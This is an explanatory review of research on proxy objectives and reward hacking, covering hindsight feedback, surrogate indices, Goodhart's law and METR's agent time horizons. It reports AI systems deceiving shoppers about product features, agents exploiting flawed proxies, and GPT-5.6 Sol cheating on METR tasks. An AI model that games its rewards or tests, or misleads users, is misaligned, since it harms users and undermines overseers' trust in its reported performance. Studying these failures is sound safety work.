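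Later models seem better. As Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports, OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

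These findings cover the models' answers but not how users fare months later. The same is true of the benchmark in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to evaluate answers in realistic conversations. An expert may well predict the effects of an answer better than a distressed user can, but this is still a prediction. None of these posts reports what happened when OpenAI trained a model on long-term satisfaction.

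### Feedback after a simulated outcome

A trainer who can't wait for the real outcome could show people a simulated one before asking for their opinion. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping assistants.

In the marketplace, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The assistant can see a table of prices and features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable choice has a utility of 1.

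Liang and colleagues used small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, choosing a product and comparing pairs of conversations. In one version it gave feedback immediately after the decision. In the other, it first received a simulated outcome, such as the news that the television did not have 8K resolution. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training. With Llama-2-7B and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the results were:

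| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When an assistant was trained with immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. In one example, no product had 8K resolution, but this assistant told the customer that two did, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none did. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern.

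Since a language model supplied all the training feedback, the fault might have lain in the simulated customer. Liang and colleagues therefore recruited 200 people and randomly assigned each to one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B. The participants received a requirement, asked about the products, made a decision and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again:

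| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant and might have released the other one. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a large difference in outcomes, at least when customers can't check what they hear. It is weaker evidence about ordinary life, where people have their own requirements, spend their own money and can read reviews.

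### What if the simulator is wrong?

Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U(s) be the customer's utility, given her decision, if the world is in state s. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

where b(s) is the probability that the customer assigns to state s after the conversation, and p(s) is the probability in a simulator that has no access to the conversation. For the television with a 30% chance of suiting the customer, exaggeration raises the foresight value to 0.8, while the hindsight value of buying it stays at −0.4. The assistant can no longer improve its score just by making the customer more hopeful.

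They also prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the customer sees more of the future. If she sees N steps of outcomes, the comparison between two conversations can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is her discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. This is the most that the unseen rewards could add up to. With rewards between 0 and 1 and N = 50, the limit is about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 but about 60 at γ = 0.99. Bringing it down to 0.05 at γ = 0.99 takes more than 750 steps, so a patient customer needs a very long simulation.

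The proof concerns only outcomes that the simulation leaves out. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the outcomes it does simulate do limited damage because they don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant has no incentive to distort them. Their experiment with a weaker simulator partly supports this. Replacing the 70B model with the assistant's own 7B model made the simulated outcomes less accurate, but true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

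But the assistant can still exploit an error in the simulator without changing it. Suppose the simulator wrongly gives the television a 70% chance of suiting the customer, so the simulated value of buying it is +0.4. An honest description leads her to buy nothing and scores 0. An exaggerated one leads her to buy the television and has an expected score of 0.4, so the assistant again scores higher by exaggerating. Hindsight therefore removes the reward for false hope only where the simulator correctly predicts which choices turn out badly.

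Outcomes in the marketplace are easy to simulate because they depend mainly on whether a product has a listed feature. Nobody has a comparable list for predicting whether a change of career will suit someone in ten years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with many stages will need more adaptive simulation.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have been training their ranking algorithms on immediate behaviour for much longer. These algorithms predict whether a user will click, reply or linger, and put the posts with the highest predictions first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared this kind of ranking with what people said they wanted to see.

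Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and answered questions about them.

Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They wanted to see the political tweets it chose less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24). Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that this algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so it was succeeding by the company's measure of engagement.

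Milli and colleagues randomised the order of the tweets but did not assign people to different feeds, so the audit can't show how either feed would affect someone over a year. Its participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, the comparison is fairly convincing evidence of the gap between engagement and stated preference, because the same people judged both sets of tweets.

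People's stated preferences also differ from the long-term outcome. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by stated preference, the selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it included fewer tweets from political opponents. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more civil ones. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found that feeds based on stated preferences resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than a random feed did. However, they exposed people to opposing views about as much as the engagement-maximising feed did.

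Randomised experiments give better evidence of how effects change over time, although they usually measure later engagement and not what people value. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects several from a workshop of 26 experts and from published reports. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from the rankings of a randomly chosen group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and about 0.4% more posts appeared on their screens, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube instead ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

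These reversals are exceptions. Most of the experts thought that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they are more interesting. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

That is reassuring for ordinary product changes, though two months is not very long. It is less reassuring for a planner trained on the short-term measure, because the tests mostly covered changes that engineers had thought worth trying, while training searches far more possibilities and keeps whatever scores well. The experts also listed changes to content quality among the exceptions, and a chatbot that learns to flatter changes the quality of its content.

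### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company can use an early measure to predict a later outcome, instead of treating the early measure as the goal. An early measure used this way is called a surrogate, and a surrogate index combines several surrogates into one prediction. For example, a streaming service might use old records to learn how customers' viewing in their first month relates to whether they still subscribe a year later. It can then test a new feature for a month and predict its effect on subscriptions.

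*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the conditions for this to work. The company must assign the new feature fairly, which randomisation ensures. The relationship between early measures and the late outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new test, a condition called comparability. The most demanding condition is surrogacy:

A ⊥ Y | S, X

Here A records whether a customer got the feature, Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measures, and X is what the company knew about the customer beforehand. The formula means that once we know S and X, knowing A doesn't help us predict Y any better. The early measures must therefore capture the feature's entire effect on the late outcome.

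Suppose that in the old records, each extra weekly hour of viewing goes with a 2-point rise in the percentage of customers who stay for a year. A new autoplay feature adds 1.5 hours a week, so the index predicts a gain of 3 points. But people with more free time both watch more and stay longer. If an extra hour causes a rise of only 0.5 points, the added viewing raises the percentage by 0.75 points. If autoplay also irritates people in a way that viewing hours don't measure, and this lowers the percentage by 1 point, the feature's overall effect is a loss of 0.25 points.

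The irritation violates surrogacy because it affects subscriptions without passing through viewing hours. The difference in free time also violates it, though less obviously. Among customers who watch ten hours a week, those with autoplay include some busy people who would otherwise have watched eight or nine. These busy people are more likely to leave than other ten-hour viewers, so knowing who had autoplay still helps to predict who will stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that this kind of hidden common cause makes the index overestimate long-term benefits. A feature can even increase engagement while reducing retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

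Surrogates have worked in some cases. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with revenue over the following 18 months. With more than one month of data, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing approach. However, Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, the music service, in which predictions from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

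Optimising a surrogate can also destroy the relationship that made it useful. One expert at the workshop described a company that finds a link between engagement after 7 days and engagement after 60, and then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer indicates that people like the product. The notifications have made comparability fail, and training a planner to raise the surrogate would reward the same tactic.

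### The case against waiting

Waiting for real outcomes avoids many of these errors, but it is slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an outcome measured a year after a conversation would reflect a model several versions old. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), a study of 200 tests at Netflix, concludes that under fairly reasonable assumptions the benefit of testing more ideas outweighs the greater reliability of measuring long-term effects directly.

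Later outcomes are also noisier, because many other events have affected them by then. Suppose one way of giving advice improves a person's outcome by 0.1 points, and a company wants that difference to be twice its standard error. If outcomes vary between people with a standard deviation of 1 point, the company needs about 800 people in each group. If a year of other events raises the standard deviation to 4 points, it needs about 12,800.

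The more serious objection is that a long-term reward also rewards the planner for influencing the measure. If an automated fitness coach is rewarded according to a satisfaction survey after six months, it can improve its score by helping people get fit, but also by persuading them to expect less or by driving away unhappy users before the survey. An immediate rating rewards the coach only for what affects that rating, whereas the survey rewards it for everything it did over six months, including gradually changing people's habits and tastes. Approval by a far-sighted overseer would avoid rewarding this influence, but the planner would again depend on somebody's forecast.

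A company can instead train the planner on early measures and keep the late outcome as a check. The planner then gets no direct reward for influencing the late outcome. But if the company keeps choosing the version with the best long-term figures, it may still select for that influence, though more slowly. The experts at the workshop agreed that even a few long experiments are valuable as checks, though companies tend to stop visibly harmful changes early and so learn less about what those changes would have done.

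## What goes wrong when an incomplete objective is maximised

Once a company sends every customer a notification on day 7, activity on day 7 stops predicting who will stay. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

The law covers a mild problem and a serious one. In the mild case, the measure exaggerates but does no harm. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants, and each score is the sum of ability and luck, which vary equally and follow normal distributions. On average, the top scorer's ability is only half as far above the mean as the score suggests, but hiring that person is still better than hiring at random. In the serious case, pushing the measure higher makes the true objective worse. This can happen when the measure leaves out something that the planner can sacrifice to score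 higher.

### A planner with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the serious case mathematically. The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers called attributes, and people want more of each. The true utility U depends on all L attributes, but the proxy depends on only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

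If the planner settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the planner could lower one of the missing attributes a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy includes, and score higher.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, which a warehouse can illustrate. Let x be a score for this month's deliveries and y a score for the condition the robots will be in next year. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget is

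2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

so each extra point of either attribute costs twice as much as the point before. Suppose the warehouse starts with x = 2 and y = 4, and the planner moves money from maintenance to deliveries:

| Deliveries (the proxy) | Condition of the robots | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

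At first the planner is right to move the money, because the warehouse was spending too much on maintenance. True utility peaks when the two scores are equal. After that the proxy keeps rising, but each small gain in deliveries requires a larger loss in maintenance. If the floor for y is 0, the planner stops at a utility of 4.25. If the floor is −100, it stops at a utility of about −96, though deliveries never score above 4.33.

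Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition for this to happen in general. For every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be compact, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than u. The condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every u, maximising the proxy pushes true utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

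The paper also gives assumptions that together guarantee compactness. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must approach zero. Utility and cost must both be sums of separate terms, one per attribute. The cost per unit of increasing any attribute must also stay above some positive minimum. The warehouse breaks this last assumption, because maintenance becomes almost free when y is very low, but its states still satisfy compactness, so the theorem applies.

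### Which tasks escape the theorem?

Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition in one respect. If the warehouse starts at x = 2 and y = 2 and the floor is 0, maximising deliveries raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, which leaves the owner slightly better off than doing nothing. The theorem shows what would happen if the floor were low enough, but the real floor may be higher than that.

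Compactness is also too strong an assumption, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we pass x + y through an S-shaped curve so that utility always lies between 0 and 1. The same states are best and worst, and the planner still ruins the robots, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires only that some omitted attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If both hold, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than when they started. The warehouse meets this condition when it starts with a utility of 6, since no state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25. This seems a better account of the danger, and it needs only people's ranking of states, not a numerical utility scale.

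Several kinds of task avoid the problem:

- The objective may be complete, as in chess, where nothing matters except the result.
- The planner may be unable to affect anything else. A program that compresses files without losing data, under fixed limits on time and memory, has little to sacrifice for a smaller file.
- A trade-off may never turn bad. If two savings accounts are equally safe and one always pays more, moving all the money there is best.
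- The omitted attribute may help the planner reach its goal. The model assumes that neglecting the robots always frees resources, but in practice neglected robots break down.

In the last case, the objective horizon matters a great deal. A planner that counts only this month's deliveries has no reason to prevent a breakdown next year, but one that counts five years of deliveries does. A longer horizon can therefore make up for some omissions without anyone adding a term to the objective. It would not protect the neighbours' sleep, because noisy night shifts don't reduce deliveries over any horizon.

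NeurIPS published the peer reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) online. One reviewer wrote that the assumption of strict increases in every attribute was "doing a lot of work". Another objected that engineers build AI systems for specific, limited tasks and test the objective for each one. That objection is weaker now that language-model agents can use a command line, since such an agent can use up many kinds of resources that its instruction doesn't cover. But the theorem concerns the limit of endless optimisation. It doesn't predict how soon utility will start to fall, and if a planner stops early, utility may only rise.

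A proxy that includes every attribute can also fail if its weights are wrong. Suppose the warehouse's proxy is 9x + y, with a floor of 0. It is highest at x = 4.17 and y = 1, where true utility is 5.17, down from 6 at the start. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post from Dovetail Research, proves a general version of this result. When resources force a trade-off, every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the best state under some proxy that increases with every attribute. In the post's example, a restaurant agent trained to value both meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction completely.

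### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

A designer might hope for a proxy that is simpler than the true objective but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

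J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans some combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room that the proxy counts. The robot may still have no reason to clean the kitchen.

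That second proxy stops being safe if the robot can choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 1 against 0.9, but has a lower true value, 1 against 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, some change of policy raises the expected return under one reward function while lowering it under another, unless the two returns always rise and fall together. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Two reward functions therefore apply different weights to the same quantities. If the policy's probabilities can vary freely, those quantities can be adjusted in small steps in any direction the environment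 allows, and some adjustment will move the two sums in opposite directions.

Over the set of all policies, a proxy is safe only if it gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Adding a potential-based bonus to the true reward produces a proxy of the second kind. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because small adjustments to a policy are still possible within that set.

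The result changes if the planner can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those that never randomise. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, there is always a proxy that is safe and useful without ranking every policy in the same order as the true reward. Restricting the planner's choices may therefore make a proxy safe when improving the proxy would not.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", with good reason. A proxy is hackable if it and the true objective rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the loss is tiny or training would never find those policies. The definition also covers harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy leaves the dishes dirty but solves climate change, though there is no need to worry that training will find such a policy.

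A weaker guarantee limits how much the planner can lose. If the proxy reward is wrong by at most e at every step, the return is wrong by at most e/(1 − γ), and a planner that maximises the proxy loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy. With e = 0.01, the limit is 0.2 points at γ = 0.9, 2 points at γ = 0.99 and 20 points at γ = 0.999. The guarantee weakens as the horizon grows because small errors have more time to add up.

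The proxy must also be nearly right everywhere, including in situations that nobody has tested. The Dovetail post considers researchers who can check only that the proxy is nearly right in most sampled situations. However strict the check, some proxy passes it and still gives its highest score to the worst possible outcome, because the score can have a spike too narrow for the sampling to catch. The proof shows that such proxies exist but, as the post acknowledges, not how likely training is to produce one.

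### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often imperfect proxies do harm in practice. They wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They sorted the errors into three types, which a city trying to reduce congestion can illustrate:

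- Misweighting: the proxy includes the right things but gives them the wrong importance, such as too small a penalty for hard acceleration.
- Wrong concept (they call this ontological): the proxy measures something different that seems to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of average journey time.
- Wrong scope: the proxy measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a period, such as only on highways, so that the congestion moves to local streets.

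A proxy that covers this month's deliveries but not next year's is an error of scope in time.

When Pan and colleagues made the agents' networks larger, the proxy reward rose but the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. These were one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with wrong concepts, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine hand-made cases are too few to rank the three types of error, and the count also depends on how agents are made more able. Longer training eventually reduced the true reward on a *Riverraid* proxy with wrong weights, although larger networks did not reduce it with either *Riverraid* proxy.

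In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size. The clearest case is a self-driving car that has to join a highway, with the average speed of all the cars as the proxy for journey time. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which scores higher because the other cars can go faster. In an invented example, 19 highway cars travel at 25 metres per second while one merges at 20, so the average is 24.75. If the merging car stops instead and the others speed up to 28, the average rises to 26.6, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

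The epidemic agent failed less obviously. Its proxy reward covered health and the economy but omitted political cost. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored very well on the proxy, but the true reward penalised it for restricting people before they could see much sign of infection.

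Sudden drops are a problem for anyone who monitors a system by extrapolating its past trend, since the trend may look good until the drop. Pan and colleagues' 2022 results come from small networks trained from scratch on single tasks. They are good evidence that greater ability can turn a harmless proxy into a harmful one, but not of how often this happens in language-model agents.

### Treating the proxy as evidence

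If a proxy is probably incomplete, a planner might do better to treat it as a clue to the true objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rewards with particular situations in mind and choose ones that work well in those situations. In symbols,

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment)

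where β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around, to give the probability of each possible true reward given the proxy that the designer wrote.

In one test, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The designer forgets about lava because there is none in the training maps. The proxy's value for lava is meaningless, since any value would have produced the same behaviour in training.

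Suppose the robot now meets a red square that it has never seen, and thinks that the square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. Each step costs 1 point. The direct route takes 5 steps and crosses the square, while a detour takes 8:

| Value of the red square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −8 |
| 0 | −5 | −8 |
| +10 | 5 | −8 |
| Average | −5 | −8 |
| Worst case | −15 | −8 |

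A robot that maximises the average of the rewards it considers plausible takes the direct route, just as it would if it were certain that the square was worth 0. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't change its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst of these rewards instead, so it takes the detour.

Their robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified each type of terrain. It also did well with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The training behaviour then depended on the classifier's labels, so the robot had to find a reward based on raw readings that fitted this behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings on some squares, and the robot went to a target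 on which both agreed.

The main drawback is that the robot is too cautious. It would walk around the red square even if the square were a pot of gold. A planner meant to pursue long-term goals will often encounter things its designers never considered, so avoiding them all could make it nearly useless.

More evidence would reduce the uncertainty about the intended objective. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each of several environments and combines the proxies into one set of probabilities. If one of those environments contained lava, its proxy would be informative about lava, but somebody has to think of including lava.

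### Asking for help

The robot could also ask about the square's value before choosing a route. It would then take the detour if the value is −10 and the direct route otherwise, for an average of (−8 − 5 + 5)/3, or about −2.7. The best average without asking is −5, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than about 2.3 points.

Researchers study this kind of exchange as an assistance game, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works with a person and learns what the person wants from their interaction. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) relates the idea to principal–agent problems in economics, where someone delegates a task to an agent whose interests may differ from their own.

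The usual objection to assistance games is that they need strong assumptions about how rational people are. To learn from a person's answer, the machine needs a theory of how people choose their answers. If it assumes that the person knows what the red square is when they are only guessing, it will enter the lava when they carelessly say "go ahead". People's answers about long-term goals are even less reliable, because those answers may involve forecasts that the person can't check. Behaviour can mislead too, because someone who pays for a gym and never goes may or may not value fitness.

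Caution and asking help only if the possibilities the robot considers include the true objective or something close to it. Suppose the robot considers only 0 and +10 as possible values for the square. The direct route is then better in every case it considers, so it sees no risk to avoid and nothing to gain by asking. If the true value is −10, the robot walks into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the robot's observations. If the robot perceived terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum would match what the designer wanted, and the method would go wrong. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows rewards of any form, but still requires a prior probability for each possible reward and a practical way to update it. Allowing almost any reward doesn't solve the problem by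 itself, because every plan would then score badly under some plausible reward, and a cautious robot would have no basis for acting.

### Correcting the proxy along the way

People can also keep control by changing the objective as the robot works. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot might do enormous damage before the first check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

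The result is better if the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for something in the proxy. The person should then ask for whichever attributes are most sensitive at the moment. In the warehouse, deliveries start out four times as sensitive as maintenance, because the next bit of x takes a quarter of the resources. Asking for deliveries therefore raises true utility until the two scores meet at 3.32, at which point the person should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach improves utility as long as the robot makes only small changes between checks. If the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant, repeatedly trading the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive leads to the best possible state.

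One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that a designer would need to know the true utility function to find the most sensitive attributes, and could then simply use that function. The reviewer also doubted that holding everything else constant is desirable. If a tree is growing and the proxy doesn't mention its height, the robot would have to keep cutting it back.

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, in which people maximise the best proxy they have, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then try to write a better proxy. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, though they may lose some of it before they notice. The rule also assumes that the system will let people switch it off.

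For long-term objectives, it is hard to tell even whether things are getting better or worse. If worn parts take a year to fail, the warehouse owner will see deliveries rise at every monthly check while the robots deteriorate. The guarantee depends on the person seeing the whole state, including wear that has not yet caused a breakdown, so checking more often won't help if nobody is measuring the wear.

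### Training for many possible rewards

Two methods from 2026 account for uncertainty about the true reward during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) starts from a reference policy, a familiar way of doing the task, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r on the situations and actions this policy produces. Many reward functions meet this condition, and the method trains the agent to do as well as possible under whichever one gives it the lowest score.

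They count reward hacking as happening only if the trained policy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. This is a more practical standard than hackability, and it allows a guarantee:

true improvement ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. D measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they reach and the actions they take there. The improvement is measured in standard deviations of the true reward.

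Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy gains 1 standard deviation on the proxy. If D is 1.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. If D is 5, the true reward is guaranteed only not to fall by more than 0.4. The guarantee is therefore weaker when an agent makes the same gain by moving further from familiar behaviour.

Liu and colleagues compared their method in five environments with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises a single proxy and penalises distance from the reference policy. Their method had better worst-case returns throughout, and higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations. The averages are more persuasive, because the method maximises worst-case returns directly, which partly explains its advantage on that measure.

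The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, and nobody can measure the correlation without knowing the true reward. Pan and colleagues found that agents hacked proxies even though most of these proxies were strongly and positively correlated with the true reward. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the reference policy never does, so the agent can't safely discover a very different and better approach. This seriously restricts long-term planning, where people often want a planner because they don't know a good approach themselves.

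*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards that look unreliable. (The "discounting" is for unreliability, not delay.) The method trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and collects several people's scores for it. It reduces the reward's weight if the networks disagree, which probably means the agent has too little experience of that action, or if the people disagree, which may mean the goal itself is unclear.

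Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds than with standard methods, and almost no safety violations when random noise of 10% to 30% affected the scores. However, those scores came from three simulated annotators, and random noise is the easiest kind of error for this method to detect because it makes annotators disagree.

The method relies on disagreement among the networks or the people to show where the reward is badly wrong, so it misses mistakes that everyone makes. If Osei's cleaning robot covers the dirt with rugs and three people score a photograph of the floor, all three may well call the floor clean, and the method will give that reward its full weight.

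## What long-running agents have done with imperfect objectives

Most of the agents in the experiments so far moved around small grids, played arcade games or served one customer at a time. Companies now give language-model agents jobs that last for hours or days, with written instructions and automatic checks as the proxy objective. When such an agent does something nobody wanted, it may have competently pursued the wrong objective, lost track of a constraint in its instructions, or behaved incoherently, with no steady aim. Rewriting the objective does little to help an agent that forgets it partway through the job.

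### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then gives an agent six tries at each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a curve fitted to its results predicts success half the time. The curve has the form

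P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, the predicted chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an 8-hour task.

This horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon doesn't show how long an agent runs. It also doesn't show how far into the future the agent's objective extends. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR means jobs like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

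In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

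The two figures differ by a factor of more than 20 because a test score is itself a proxy for the ability to do the work. METR also cautions that the wording of prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate does not depend on the model alone.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models also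 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even on the original tasks, doubling the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

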